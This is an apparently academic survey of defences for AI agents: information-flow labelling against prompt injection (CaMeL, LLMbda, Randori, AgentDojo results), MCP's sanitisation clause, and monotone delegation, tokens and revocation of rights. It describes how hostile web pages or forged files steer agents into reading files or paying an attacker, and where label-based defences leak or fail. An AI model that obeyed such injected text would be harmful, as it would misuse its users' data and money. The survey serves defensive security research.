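Untrusted text can affect whether a step happens, so labeling data alone is not enough. If a program reads notes.txt whenever the page contains the word "urgent", the decision to read the file is untrusted even though the file name is trusted. The language therefore keeps a second label for the decisions that led to the current step and adds it to whatever the step produces.

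Even then, a system that only tracks what actually happens can miss the effect of a step that a program skips. Garby and colleagues found such a gap in CaMeL, an earlier system, with an example about leaking an account balance by email. The same pattern in the running example looks like this:

```
skip := true;  act := true
if page contains "go" then skip := false
if skip then act := false
if act then Read(notes.txt)
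```

If the page contains "go", `skip` becomes false and gets the label U. The program then doesn't run the third line, so `act` stays true, keeps its trusted label, and the program reads the file. If the page doesn't contain "go", the third line sets `act` to false and the program doesn't read the file. The page's content therefore determines whether the file is read, even though `act`, which the last condition tests, is labelled trusted in both runs.

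The standard remedy is to stop the program when an untrusted decision is about to change a trusted variable, which happens here on the second line. LLMbda programs can change only the conversation, so the interpreter applies this check to those changes.

With a single conversation, one web page would make all of the model's later replies untrusted. Garby and colleagues avoid this by letting a program open a temporary, empty conversation, put the page's text there, and bring back only the result, so the main conversation never contains the page and stays trusted. For example, a model working from the user's request alone can plan to fetch the page, have a separate model call summarise it, and show the result to the user. The summary carries the label U, and the host can display it freely but cannot use it as a file name or web address for a protected tool. This generalises Willison's dual-LLM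 pattern, in which a privileged model issues tool calls without seeing untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text and cannot call tools.

### Acting on what the assistant reads

Some useful tasks require an assistant to act on untrusted text, such as paying the amount on an invoice, or finding a friend's bank details on a website and sending $50. These tasks conflict with Biba's 1977 integrity model, which Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, summarises as no reading down and no writing up. The first rule means that a trusted process may not read less trusted data, so a host that followed it literally could not open the web page.

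MCP now relies on such flows. The July 2026 version has no sessions, so Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) advises that servers that keep state between calls, such as a shopping basket, return an identifier, which the model passes as an argument to later calls. Because the identifier comes from a tool's output, strict noninterference would forbid the later calls that add items to the basket.

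The usual response is endorsement, in which a program deliberately relabels a chosen value as trusted. Garby and colleagues give the example of an agent that sorts incoming email. A quarantined model reads a message and picks a category. If the category is on a fixed list, the program endorses it and uses it as the subject of a reply. With eight categories, an attacker who fully controls the email has three bits of influence, since they can choose among eight subjects but can't write their own.

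The host could endorse only basket identifiers that exactly match one the same server issued during the same task. If there were two baskets, a hostile page could still get the wrong one chosen. Model Context Protocol recommends that servers that authenticate callers also check, on every call, that the caller is allowed to use the identifier.

Endorsement changes what the host has to guarantee. Let `E(t)` be the values that the host endorses after reading text t. For a host whose other choices are fixed, the condition becomes:

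```
∀ q, t, t′ : E(t) = E(t′) ⇒ Priv(q, t) = Priv(q, t′)
```

The page may affect privileged actions only through the endorsed values. This makes the phrase "except where a stated rule allows it" precise.

The condition doesn't require an endorsed value to be correct or harmless. If the host endorses a bank account number from a web page, a false number satisfies the formula as well as a true one, and the attacker has far more than eight options. The condition also doesn't restrict which values the host may endorse, so a host that endorses the entire page satisfies it trivially.

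LLMbda's theorem for programs that use endorsement covers only secrecy. It guarantees that relabelling data as trusted never makes secret data public, whatever untrusted inputs the attacker supplies. The interpreter ensures this by replacing only the trust part of the label. Garby and colleagues offer no corresponding guarantee about trust, since endorsement is meant to weaken such guarantees. They do describe two optional restrictions: limiting endorsement to values from a small set, and preventing endorsed code from generating code with further endorsements.

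### What "sanitize" could mean

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a requirement that seems to address content directly. Its July 2026 specification states that servers "MUST" validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and "sanitize tool outputs". The clause dates back to at least the March 2025 specification and also appears in the November 2025 version. The current text does not define a sanitised output.

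The same document shows what a definition would look like when it requires a tool's structured output to conform to any schema the server publishes for it. A weather tool's schema might require numbers for the temperature and humidity and a string for the conditions, and a program can check any result against that. But "Partly cloudy" and three paragraphs of instructions are both valid strings. A schema that allowed only ten descriptions of the weather would exclude the instructions, like the fixed list of email categories, but a web page can't be reduced to such a list.

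For free text, the nearest precedent is cleaning the input to databases and web browsers. This works because a database has a grammar that fixes which characters end a piece of data and begin a command, so a programmer can neutralise those characters. A language model has no such grammar. A server could remove text that browsers don't display, which would have removed the paragraph in the Snyk attack, but the same paragraph could have had the same effect if it had been visible.

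A rule that content must contain no instructions would block legitimate content and admit some attacks. Recipes, manuals and README files consist largely of instructions, and a user may want a summary of one. The message "our bank details have changed, and the new account number is as follows" contains no instructions but can still redirect a payment.

A server could also run a detector and require that the text score below some threshold. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, a specification for software that sits between an agent and its servers, takes this approach. The gateway scans each response for prompt injection, leaked credentials, personal data and web addresses that could carry data out, and blocks, sanitises or logs it. A program can at least evaluate this kind of predicate. Garby and colleagues object that people will find a new way around every detector, and that detectors guarantee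 nothing. Their objection is fair as a point about proof, but a detector can still reduce the number of successful attacks.

The predicate that users actually need is that the text would not change the host's privileged actions:

```
Safe(t) ≜ ∀ q : Priv(q, t) = Priv(q, neutral)
```

Here `neutral` is some text known to be harmless. This is noninterference again, and a server cannot check whether it holds, because that depends on the model, the user's request and the other tools connected to the host. MCP's architecture deliberately prevents each server from seeing the full conversation or the other servers. The clause therefore assigns the duty to the participant that has the least information about what the text could do.

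Zheng and Zhang nevertheless treat the clause as a firm requirement, so they count a failure as a breach of the MCP standard rather than a missing feature. Zheng and colleagues tested compliance by sending five injection texts through MCP's software library, which passed on all five unmodified. They also tested three official reference servers. The web-fetching server let through all five test texts, the SQLite server let through all three texts stored in its database tables, and the Git server let through attacks by all three routes tested.

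This finding holds even though "sanitize" is vague, because software that does nothing to its output doesn't sanitise it under any definition. The server results matter more than the library result, because the clause applies to servers and a general-purpose library should arguably leave the text alone. None of these tests measured whether a model would follow instructions in the text.

Labeling content by its source can fail when the content is stored and reused. A host might reasonably trust the user's own database more than the web. But if an earlier task saved text from a hostile page in that database, the text would come back labeled as trusted unless the database had also stored its original label. MCP lets a server annotate content with its intended audience, priority and time of last change, but the specification lists no annotation for trust. Even if it did, a host could not rely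 on one from an untrusted server.

### Theorems and tests

Two systems from 2025 use labels and also separate privileged from quarantined models. In CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, the privileged model turns the user's request into a program before it sees any untrusted data, and an interpreter tracks labels while the program runs. In FIDES, by Costa and colleagues, a fixed agent loop tracks the labels. Garby and colleagues compare the guarantees of both systems with their own, so they have an interest in the outcome, but they describe the gaps specifically enough for others to check.

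The noninterference theorem for FIDES covers one agent loop with any set of tools. Its secrecy guarantee does not cover leaks through decisions that depend on secret data, and it treats the model as deterministic. FIDES also has an option that lets values from small sets, such as yes or no, pass a policy check, but Costa and colleagues left it off in their evaluation.

CaMeL allows a much wider range of programs but has no comparable theorem, and the CaMeL paper calls formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work. Besides the skipped assignment, Garby and colleagues found that an untrusted value became trusted when it was inserted into text. They also found a leak in the loop that requests a new program from the model after an error. The loop runs outside the interpreter that tracks labels, and whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret. Each attempt can therefore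 reveal one bit, and an attacker who can trigger enough attempts can recover the whole secret.

LLMbda's main theorem covers every program in the language, including programs that the model writes while the agent is running. Suppose that two starting points look the same to an observer who sees only trusted values. The theorem compares the probabilities μ and ν of what that observer sees at the end of each run. These may add up to less than one, because a run may never finish or the interpreter may halt it. The theorem states that μ and ν are compatible:

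```
∃ ω : μ ≤ ω ∧ ν ≤ ω ∧ total(ω) ≤ 1
```

For example, suppose that with the harmless page the assistant reads notes.txt in 50% of runs, does not read it in 40% and never finishes in 10%. With the hostile page, the figures are 45%, 50% and 5%. The larger figure for each visible outcome is 50%, and the two add up to exactly 100%, so the theorem allows this difference. If the hostile page instead raised the share of reads from 10% to 90% and every run finished, the larger figures would add up to 180%, which the theorem rules out. When every run finishes, the probabilities must be identical for both pages. Otherwise, half the sum of the differences in the visible outcomes' probabilities can be at most the average share of unfinished runs. In the first case, the differences are 5 and 10 percentage points, so half their sum is 7.5, which is exactly the average of 10% and 5%.

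A page can still stop the assistant from finishing, because a program halts when it reaches a forbidden step. The theorem therefore does not protect against an attacker who only wants to disrupt the user's work.

The proof compares both runs with a simplified one that replaces each computation with an empty value as soon as its label becomes untrusted. The simplified run never uses the untrusted text, so its probabilities are the same for both pages. It also reaches each visible outcome at least as often as the real runs do, so it supplies the ω that the definition needs. Garby and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, software that verifies mathematical proofs. They also wrote the interpreter in Lean, so the theorem applies to the actual program that calls the model.

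The theorem holds only if the developer labels each data source correctly and puts a check in each sensitive tool. The proofs treat all data sources as part of the program, which Garby and colleagues list as a limitation. The link between the theorem and the running interpreter also assumes that each model reply depends only on chance and the conversation sent to the model. A model service that remembered text from one conversation and used it in another would break this assumption and the separation between the quarantined and main conversations.

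Randori is an agent built to test whether an assistant can follow such strict rules and still be usable. It first tests its program on made-up data, where error messages are trustworthy, and runs it on real data only once the program works. This avoids CaMeL's retry loop, which can leak information. The model may write endorsements into the program, but only before it has seen any untrusted data.

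Randori was tested on the banking part of AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides hostile instructions in the data an agent reads. The banking part has 16 user tasks and nine attacks on each, and every combination was run three times. CaMeL was also rerun with its policy checks on and off.

| System | Model | Tasks completed without attack | Attacked runs resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 430 of 432 |
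| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 36 of 48 | 432 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 432 of 432 |
| Randori without endorsement | Qwen3.7-plus | 30 of 48 | 432 of 432 |
| Randori without endorsement | MiMo-v2.5 | 26 of 48 | 432 of 432 |
| CaMeL, checks off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 239 of 240 |
| CaMeL, checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 378 of 382 |
| CaMeL, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 231 of 231 |
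| CaMeL, checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 357 of 357 |

CaMeL's totals are smaller because some of its attacked runs did not finish. Randori completes about twice as many tasks as CaMeL with its checks on, but Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, so the two results are not fully comparable. Endorsement accounts for five or six of the 48 runs.

CaMeL resisted more than 99% of attacks even with its checks off, so label checks could prevent almost no additional attacks on this benchmark. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs a tool that the program for the user's task would never call, so writing the program before reading any untrusted data is enough to defeat it. The theorem is therefore a stronger argument for labels than these scores, and it also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

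Planning first can also fail. In one task, CaMeL had to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With its checks turned off, CaMeL wrote a program that could carry out any instruction in the file using any tool, which gave control back to whoever wrote the file.

Two newer systems use the type checker of an existing programming language to check the model's code before it runs. TypeGuard, by Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, uses Haskell. According to Garby and colleagues, it resisted all 105 attacks in the Slack part of the AgentDojo benchmark, but turning its policies on cut the number of completed tasks from 15 of 21 to 8. Zhou and colleagues observed that many of the tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit". TACIT, by Odersky and colleagues, uses Scala and failed in one of 1,926 trials across all four parts of the benchmark. Both systems let the model write more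 code after it has read untrusted data, so they depend much more on their checks than CaMeL does. Neither has a machine-checked theorem about the whole agent.

PCAS, by Palumbo and colleagues, keeps a graph of which messages and tool results each later call depended on, and checks policies against it. Tallam reports that PCAS raised compliance with those policies from 48% to 93% across several leading models. These figures measure how well agents follow stated rules, so they aren't comparable with the AgentDojo scores.

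Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task. The user asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment described in it, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent endorsed what it read and paid the attacker. Without endorsement, both the attack and the legitimate task fail. Debenedetti and colleagues encountered the same case with CaMeL and excluded it from the attacks they meant to stop. Labels can't distinguish the genuine file from the forged one because both come from the same source and feed the same action.

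Separating them requires some account of what the user meant. Song and colleagues (2026), at UC Berkeley and ETH Zurich, propose four properties that depend on context in this way. Tallam lists them as task alignment, action alignment, source authorisation and data isolation. Tallam connects source authorisation with keeping rights intact as agents pass work on, and data isolation with the danger that an agent combines two permitted sources into something nobody permitted. In the payment case, such a check would have to compare the payment with the user's request. But the user asked for whatever payment the file described, so the request gives no reason to refuse the forged one.

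## Monotone delegation

A host that never lets a web page choose its actions may still hand part of a task to another agent, and it must then decide what that agent may do. Tallam asks whether a delegation carries the giver's authority, the receiver's authority or neither. Monotone delegation restricts the answer by requiring that rights never grow as they are passed on. To write this as a formula, we must choose what to compare the rights with, and there are at least four candidates.

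### Grants and four candidate formulas

The state machine for the running example recorded a delegation as a giver, a receiver and a right, which doesn't show where the giver got the right. A fuller record, called a grant here, has six fields:

```
g = [giver, receiver, rights, limits, expiry, parent]
```

A grant's limits are restrictions such as a maximum amount, and its parent is the earlier grant that the giver is passing on. A grant has no parent if the giver owns the right, as a user owns the files on their computer. Suppose the user lets an assistant read two files, and the assistant enlists a second agent, which enlists a third.

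| Grant | Giver | Receiver | Rights | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | User | Assistant | Read notes, read budget | None |
| G2 | Assistant | Second agent | Read notes | G1 |
| G3 | Second agent | Third agent | Read notes | G2 |

The second agent also has a right of its own, to read the archive of the company that runs it. Leaving limits and expiry aside for now, the four candidates for every grant g with a parent are:

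```
Original   g.rights ⊆ initial[g.giver]
Current    g.rights ⊆ rights[g.giver]
Parent     g.rights ⊆ g.parent.rights
Root       g.rights ⊆ Root(g).rights
```

Here `initial[p]` is the set of rights p had at the start, and `Root(g)` is the grant at the top of the chain, which is G1. As before, the assistant already holds what the user gave it when the run starts. The formulas give different results once we vary what the second agent puts into G3.

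| Rights in G3 | Original | Current | Parent | Root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read notes | False | True | True | True |
| Read notes, read budget | False | False | False | True |
| Read archive | True | True | False | False |

Zheng and Zhang use Original in their model of A2A. Original is false for the harmless chain, because the second agent did not start with the right to read the notes. Under a literal reading of the formula, an agent can never pass on a right that it only received. Their description of the attack, in which an agent receives a right and hands it to a third agent, fits this reading. But they also write that re-delegation "must not amplify scope", which would allow an agent to pass on exactly what it received. A2A fails this check in their analysis, and under the literal reading an ordinary subcontract would be enough to make it fail. A modeller could instead add every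 right an agent receives to its "original" set, but the set would then include rights that the agent has since lost.

Root permits too much in the second row. The assistant withheld the budget file from the second agent, but Root still lets that agent delegate access to it because the user's original grant includes the file.

The third row is less clear-cut because the second agent may well be entitled to share its own company's archive. But that right did not come from the user, and Current can't separate it from rights that did because it puts all of an agent's rights in one set. If the second agent worked for two users, Alice and Bob, Current would let it pass on Bob's files as part of Alice's task. Parent prevents this by tying each grant to the one it came from. If the third agent needs the archive, *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) recommends getting a new grant from whoever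 has the authority to give it, "rather than pretending the parent delegated it".

Parent therefore fits the definition best. It also implies Root, because a subset of a subset is a subset, however long the chain.

### Withdrawing a right upstream

Suppose the user withdraws the assistant's right to read the notes after all three grants exist. The set `rights[assistant]` then contains only the budget file, but the signed grants do not change.

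| Formula | G2 | G3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | False, as before |
| Current | False | True |
| Parent | True | True |
| Root | True | True |

A withdrawal changes only Current, and only for the grant directly below it. The second agent still has the right in `rights`, so G3 still passes and the third agent can keep reading the notes. If the system then removes the right from the second agent, G3 fails too, and the correction moves down the chain one hop at a time. Parent and Root compare documents that the withdrawal leaves unchanged, so they can't detect it.

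*AgentCap* and *Agent-ZTA*, two proposals from November 2026, separate the two questions. In *Agent-ZTA* (2026), an agent's delegated authority is at most the intersection of all the rights granted along its path, and its effective authority at a given time is a subset of that. A valid credential establishes only the outer bound. For the running example, this becomes a condition on use:

```
Usable(g, r) ≜ r ∈ g.rights ∧ r ∉ withdrawn[g] ∧ now < g.expiry
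               ∧ (g.parent = none ∨ Usable(g.parent, r))

Call(p, s, r, g) ⇒ g.receiver = p ∧ Usable(g, r)
```

`withdrawn[g]` holds the rights the giver has taken back from grant g. `Call` has a new argument, the grant the caller relies on, so an agent working for two users must state whose permission it is using. When the user withdraws the right to the notes from G1, that right immediately stops being usable under G2 and G3. A grant with a later expiry date than its parent's still ends when its parent does.

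This condition protects the files even if someone issues a grant that is too wide, because the right must appear in every grant up to the root. Checking Parent when an agent issues the grant is still useful, since it reveals the mistake or attack earlier. *AgentCap* (2026) does both. Its verifier starts at the last grant and works up to the root. At each hop it checks the signature, compares the grant with a copy of its parent's limits from the time of delegation, and checks for revocation. It never relies on an earlier finding that the chain was valid.

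### What "subset" means for amounts, paths and dates

So far a right has been a plain name. A real right has limits, and "pay up to $50" is not literally a member of a set containing "pay up to $100". We can fix this by defining r ⊑ s to mean that every action r permits is also one that s permits. A child grant is then narrower than its parent if some right in the parent covers each right in the child:

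```
∀ r ∈ g.rights : ∃ s ∈ g.parent.rights : r ⊑ s
```

Each type of limit needs its own comparison, and most have a trap.

| Limit | The child is narrower if | A comparison that goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Its maximum is no higher | $50 per payment looks equal to $50 in total, but allows any number of payments |
| Path | Its folder lies inside the parent's | `/notes-private` begins with the text `/notes`, but is a different folder |
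| Dates | Its period lies inside the parent's | An earlier end date doesn't help if the start date is also earlier |
| Further hops | It allows fewer | An empty field could mean none or unlimited |
| Forbidden actions | Its list contains the parent's | A shorter list looks narrower, but permits more |

The comparison can also reject a grant that is narrow enough, which is inconvenient but does not weaken security. For example, if the parent has one right to read records from 2024 and another to read records from 2025, the two together cover a single right to read both years, but neither does alone.

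When rights are written in ordinary language, there may be no rule for deciding whether one is narrower than another. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* gives the example of reading one customer's case, which is narrower than reading all support records. A program can conclude this only if someone has recorded that the case belongs to the support records. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) accepts that a general ordering remains specific to each domain. Two companies that run agents in the same delegation chain therefore have to agree on how to compare rights as well as on the token format.

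*Bounded Agents* (2026) computes the narrower right instead of checking a proposed one. At each hop, trusted infrastructure finds the largest right covered by both the rights passed down and those allowed for the receiver's role, called their "meet". Agents don't make the comparison, so they can't get it wrong, but someone still has to define the meet for each type of limit.

Amounts that agents use up are harder still. If the assistant may spend $100 and gives two agents $100 each, neither grant exceeds its parent, yet the agents can spend $200 in total. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* therefore requires that the children's combined budgets stay within what the parent has left, and that the system update that balance in one indivisible step. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) points out that agents that narrow their tokens without contacting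 anyone can't determine which of two children owns the last unit of a budget.

### Tokens that carry their own restrictions

A restriction-carrying token is a credential that contains the limits on its own use, so that a server can apply them without having met the agents further up the chain. Macaroons, which researchers at Google introduced in 2014, let anyone who holds a token add restrictions but not remove them. They use HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a text into a short code from which nobody can work out the key. In the running example, the file server has a secret key k:

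```
sig₀ = HMAC(k, token number)
sig₁ = HMAC(sig₀, "file = notes.txt")
sig₂ = HMAC(sig₁, "time < 18:00")
```

The file server gives the assistant a token with `sig₀`. The assistant adds the restriction to notes.txt, computes `sig₁`, and passes on the restriction and `sig₁` but not `sig₀`. The second agent adds a time limit and computes `sig₂` in the same way, then passes the token to the third agent. To drop a restriction, the third agent would need an earlier code, which it can't recover from `sig₂`. The file server has k, so it can recompute the series of codes, compare the last one with the code it received, and test every restriction.

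With this design, nobody has to show that a new restriction is narrower than the old ones, because the server applies them all and a looser one has no effect. However, the server must refuse any token with a restriction it cannot interpret.

Prakash (2026) objects in *AIP* that any server able to check a macaroon can also forge one, because both require the same secret key. This is a serious problem when several companies' servers share a key, but a minor one when only the server that owns the files has it, since that server can read them anyway. Prakash also considers macaroon restrictions too simple for time or budget limits. This seems too harsh, because the checking server decides what a restriction means, and expiry times are a common restriction.

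Biscuit, a later token format, uses public-key signatures instead. Each block of the token contains a public key, and whoever adds the next block signs it with the matching private key. Any server that knows the issuer's public key can check the token without being able to forge one. Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol builds on Biscuit and adds rules for carrying the tokens over MCP and A2A. The first block sets the rights, a budget ceiling, the maximum number of hops and an expiry time. Each later block identifies the giver and receiver, narrows the rights and records the purpose, and verification fails if a block widens any right or limit. Each block adds 340 to 380 bytes, and checking a chain of five takes less than a millisecond.

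In Prakash's tests, the software rejected all 600 attack attempts, which covered six categories. The same person designed the protocol and the attacks, so the result shows that the checks work as intended, but not that the list of attacks is complete. *InterSAGE* (2026), which describes a competing protocol, objects that a verifier has to run an engine for Datalog, a language for logical rules, to detect a malformed token. It also objects that the single-issuer design fails to detect when a company in the middle of the chain widens the rights.

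The appendix to *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) explains why a dishonest agent in a signed chain can't widen its rights. Suppose the second agent gives the third a certificate for the whole folder. The verifier compares that certificate with the second agent's own, which the assistant signed, so the second agent can't alter it. If the assistant is dishonest too, the verifier finds the excess one level up, and so on up to an ancestor that nobody has compromised. The argument assumes that nobody can forge signatures and that the verifier makes every comparison. The second assumption isn't safe in practice. Prakash cites a 2025 scan by the security firm Knostic of about 2,000 MCP servers, none of which had authentication.

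A rule that delegation can only narrow rights doesn't determine whether an agent may delegate them at all. Macaroons leave that decision to the holder. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) argues that the owner of shared data should instead decide whether a business partner may pass it to another agent. Its design lets the owner set a limit on delegation, in the paper's example one further hop, and the holder can narrow the rights within that limit. *AgentCap* requires an explicit rule for each pair of agent types, such as a planner delegating to a search agent, and rejects any delegation chain longer than the rule permits.

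### OAuth token exchange and drafts for agents

MCP already uses the OAuth authorisation standard, and RFC 8693 defines how to exchange one OAuth token for another. The second agent sends its token to an authorisation server instead of narrowing it itself, names the service it wants to use, and receives a new token. Prakash reports that A2A supports such exchanges.

RFC 8693 defines the request and reply for a token exchange. The client can ask for a particular scope, but the server decides what to grant. The message format doesn't force the new token to be narrower than the old one, so monotone delegation depends on how each company configures its server. The exchange also creates no lasting link between the two tokens. If the old token is revoked, the server may revoke the new one too, but the standard doesn't require it.

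The standard has an optional field for the current actor, in which the issuer can nest earlier actors, so Prakash's claim that an exchange leaves no record of the original chain is too strong. However, a server that receives the token must base its decision only on the current actor and the token's top-level contents, and the names of earlier actors are included only for information.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, has several drafts on agents, but none is a standard yet. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and it expires after six months unless its author renews it. Prakash found in March 2026 that no draft both allowed narrowing by the holder and worked across several protocols. One draft, AIMS, still had the placeholder "TODO Security" for its section on authorisation. Later drafts address delegation more directly.

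- Miller (2026), in *Zero-Trust Intent Protocol (ZTIP)*, places each signed delegation inside the next, from a user or another trusted root down to the last agent or tool, and requires the scope never to grow. The draft's own expiry date is 29 October 2026.
- *Agent Delegation Receipts* (2026) makes the user's private key the only one that can sign a receipt, and the agent must verify a receipt before it acts. In the June version, *Agent Delegation Receipts* also defines a "micro-receipt" for a single action outside the original scope. This widens what the agent may do, but it doesn't break monotone delegation if the user signs it, because the additional right comes from the user and not from the agent.
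- *AIC Certificate* (2026) puts an agent's principal, rights and delegation limits in a certificate that a server can check while it sets up an encrypted connection, without asking an authorisation server.

Another draft, Transaction Tokens for Agents, passes information about the user and the acting agent along a chain of calls. According to Prakash, it has no rules for narrowing authority, so each service gets the same authority as its caller. This satisfies monotone delegation, which allows rights to stay equal, but it may give the last agent in the chain far more authority than it needs.

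### Revocation down a chain

The `Usable` rule assumes that every grant has one parent, but an agent can receive the same right from two others. Suppose the user authorises the assistant and a calendar agent, both of them let the second agent read the notes, and the second agent passes that right to the third. If the assistant then withdraws its grant, the second agent still has the grant from the calendar agent.

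Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, treat the grants as arrows in a graph G and define who should lose authority when someone removes the arrow e:

```
T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})
```

`reach(G)` is the set of agents reachable from a trusted root by following the arrows, and the backslash means "without". An agent loses its authority only if every path to it used e. Here no agent loses authority, because the second agent is still reachable through the calendar agent.

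One common method revokes the receiver and everything below it, so the second and third agents would lose access that the calendar agent still supports. Another common method revokes only what a company can see in its own records. If the assistant's grant was the only one and the third agent belongs to another company, the third agent would wrongly keep its access.

Processing withdrawals separately can also fail. If the assistant and the calendar agent both withdraw, each withdrawal looks harmless by itself because the other path remains. A system that combines the two separate results would revoke nothing, even though both paths are gone.

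Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had several parents, and in eight, agents from different companies shared a child agent. These proportions depend on the workflows they chose, but shared agents evidently do occur when workflows run.

Their formula tracks agents rather than individual grants, so in the running example the third agent can keep reading. Under `Usable`, the third agent loses access if its grant lists the assistant's withdrawn grant as its parent. To restore access, the second agent would have to issue a new grant based on the calendar agent's. The stricter rule makes clear whose permission each call relies on, but it interrupts legitimate work. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) proposes avoiding the interruption by having the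 system check the authorisation again using the remaining grants and, if they are sufficient, record them as the new basis for the work.

Each right also needs its own graph. If the assistant had granted access to the notes and the calendar agent had granted access only to the calendar, the second agent would still be reachable after the assistant's withdrawal, but no longer for the notes. Liu and colleagues' formula requires only one surviving path, so it doesn't fit a policy where two parents must both approve.

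These rules are exact only for revocations that the verifier knows about. Liu and colleagues leave delivering revocations to another layer. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* calls for a maximum delay in each delegation record, along with short-lived grants and an online check for risky actions. Parakhin (2026), as summarised by Tallam, argues that time limits suit fast agents badly. An agent that makes ten calls a second with a token valid for five minutes could make 3,000 calls after its revocation. If the token instead requires a new check after every 20 calls, the agent can make at most 20 calls after revocation, however fast it works.

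### The Delegation Chain Calculus

Patil (2026), in *SentinelAgent*, combines narrowing, revocation and several other requirements in a "Delegation Chain Calculus" for US federal agencies. Each delegation is a token with nine parts:

```
τ = (id, src, dst, σ, ι, π, h_p, t_exp, sig)
```

Each token contains an identifier, the giver and the receiver, the permitted actions σ, a numerical representation ι of the task's purpose, and the set π of policy rules that apply. It also contains a hash of the parent token (a short code that changes if anyone alters that token), an expiry time and a signature. The calculus has six deterministic properties and a seventh, probabilistic one, which concerns whether each subtask still serves the user's purpose.

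| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Authority narrowing | σᵢ₊₁ ⊆ σᵢ for consecutive tokens |
| Policy preservation | π₀ ⊆ πⱼ for every later token |
| Forensic reconstructibility | The parent hashes lead from any action back to the user |
| Cascade containment | A limit on unauthorised actions between the discovery of a violation and its containment |
| Scope-action conformance | An agent calls only the operations listed for its permitted actions |
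| Output conformance | An agent returns only the types of output listed for them |

In Patil's example, a citizen applies for disability benefits. An intake agent is allowed to read records and check eligibility, but it passes only the right to read records to a second agent. When the second agent tries to send data to an outside address, a proxy blocks the call because the operation isn't on its list of permitted operations.

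Authority narrowing is the Parent formula from the three-hop chain. Policy preservation works in the opposite direction, since rules may accumulate but not disappear. It compares each token only with the root, which leaves a gap like the one in Root. Suppose a contractor adds its own rule and then passes the task to another agency. If the contractor's rule disappears at that point, the formula remains true because the rule was not in the original set.

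Cascade containment also varies with risk. For high-risk tools, the system checks every call, so a revoked agent can take no further action. For medium-risk tools, the agent checks for revocation at intervals and can continue until the next check. For low-risk tools, the stated limit is infinite, so the property guarantees only a later audit.

One trusted service issues every token. An agent that wants to delegate sends it the proposed rights, and the service signs a token only if they are a subset of the agent's own. When it detects a violation, it revokes the offending token and all its descendants. The service evaluates sets and signatures and doesn't follow instructions in text, so prompt injection can't make it sign a token that exceeds the agent's rights. Authority narrowing holds because agents can't sign tokens themselves. For the same reason, Patil calls the service a single point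 of trust, since every guarantee is void if an attacker takes it over. Patil simulated a version in which two of three copies of the service must sign, and it tolerated one faulty copy.

Patil describes the properties as "enforced by construction" and distinguishes this from a mathematical derivation that is independent of the implementation. The properties hold because the service is designed to enforce them, much as a programming language's type guarantees depend on a correct compiler. If the function that compares two sets has a bug, authority narrowing fails.

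Patil also used TLC to check a TLA+ model of the six deterministic properties at two sizes, with 368,509 and 2,744,789 states, and found no violations. This was expected, because the model describes the service with its checks in place. The run is still useful because it shows that, at those sizes, issuing, narrowing and revoking don't interact in a way that bypasses a check. But it provides little evidence about A2A or MCP, where no such service stands between the agents, and it didn't cover the prototype's roughly 350 lines of code.

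Authority narrowing can be proved by induction for chains of any length, without a bounded search. A chain starts with one token, the service adds a token only if its rights are a subset of its parent's, and nothing else creates tokens. It remains to be shown that the program does what the model assumes and that every tool refuses a request without a valid token.

### FSM-MCP and AITH

*A Formal Security Framework for Model Context Protocol-Based Tool Access* (Alam, 2026) presents FSM-MCP, which arranges users, orchestrating agents, sub-agents and MCP servers in a hierarchy of trust. FSM-MCP assumes its rules on delegation, trust boundaries and minimal tool access as axioms. Anything derived from these rules therefore applies only to a deployment that satisfies them, which has to be established separately for each deployment.

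Alam simulated five types of attack, including privilege escalation and prompt injection across agents, on three public benchmarks. The framework reduced successful attacks by 91.3% and increased the average delay by 4.7%. It combines restricted tokens with signed manifests, cleaned context and authenticated messages, so the overall figure doesn't isolate the effect of the delegation rules. Some simulated attacks still succeeded, which a guarantee would have ruled out.

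*AITH* (Chen, 2026) presents a protocol for the link between a person and an agent. The person signs one certificate that sets the agent's boundaries, using a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. Software then compares each action with those boundaries in six checks, which include fixed limits, rate limits and conditions for asking the person, so each action doesn't need a new signature. In a simulation of 100,000 operations, the agent carried out 79.5% on its own, referred 6.1% to a person and had 14.4% blocked. These shares depend on the mix of operations in the simulation and don't measure how many decisions were right.

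Chen verified five security theorems with Tamarin, a tool that proves properties of cryptographic protocols. Unlike TLC, Tamarin can cover any number of sessions. The proofs assume the Dolev-Yao attacker and treat a signature as unforgeable whatever algorithm produces it, so they assume resistance to quantum computers rather than prove it. The formal model is available from Chen on request, which makes it harder for others to check that the model matches the protocol.

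AITH also sends revocations, which Chen says take effect within one second. That can be true on a working network, but a Dolev-Yao attacker can hold the message back. Against such an attacker, the agent's software would have to stop by itself whenever it had not recently received confirmation that the certificate was still valid.

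## What narrowing of rights leaves out

The Parent formula compares each grant with the one above it, and `Usable` checks that nobody further up has withdrawn the right. Both follow a single chain of grants. Agents can pass these checks at every hop and still spend money the user never offered, or give a file to someone who had no right to read it.

### A limit that two agents share

Suppose an assistant has $100 to spend, and one agent books a hotel while another books a train, each with a limit of $100. Parent does not stop each agent from spending the full $100, for a total of $200. To prevent this, the system has to keep a running total of their spending, which no grant contains.

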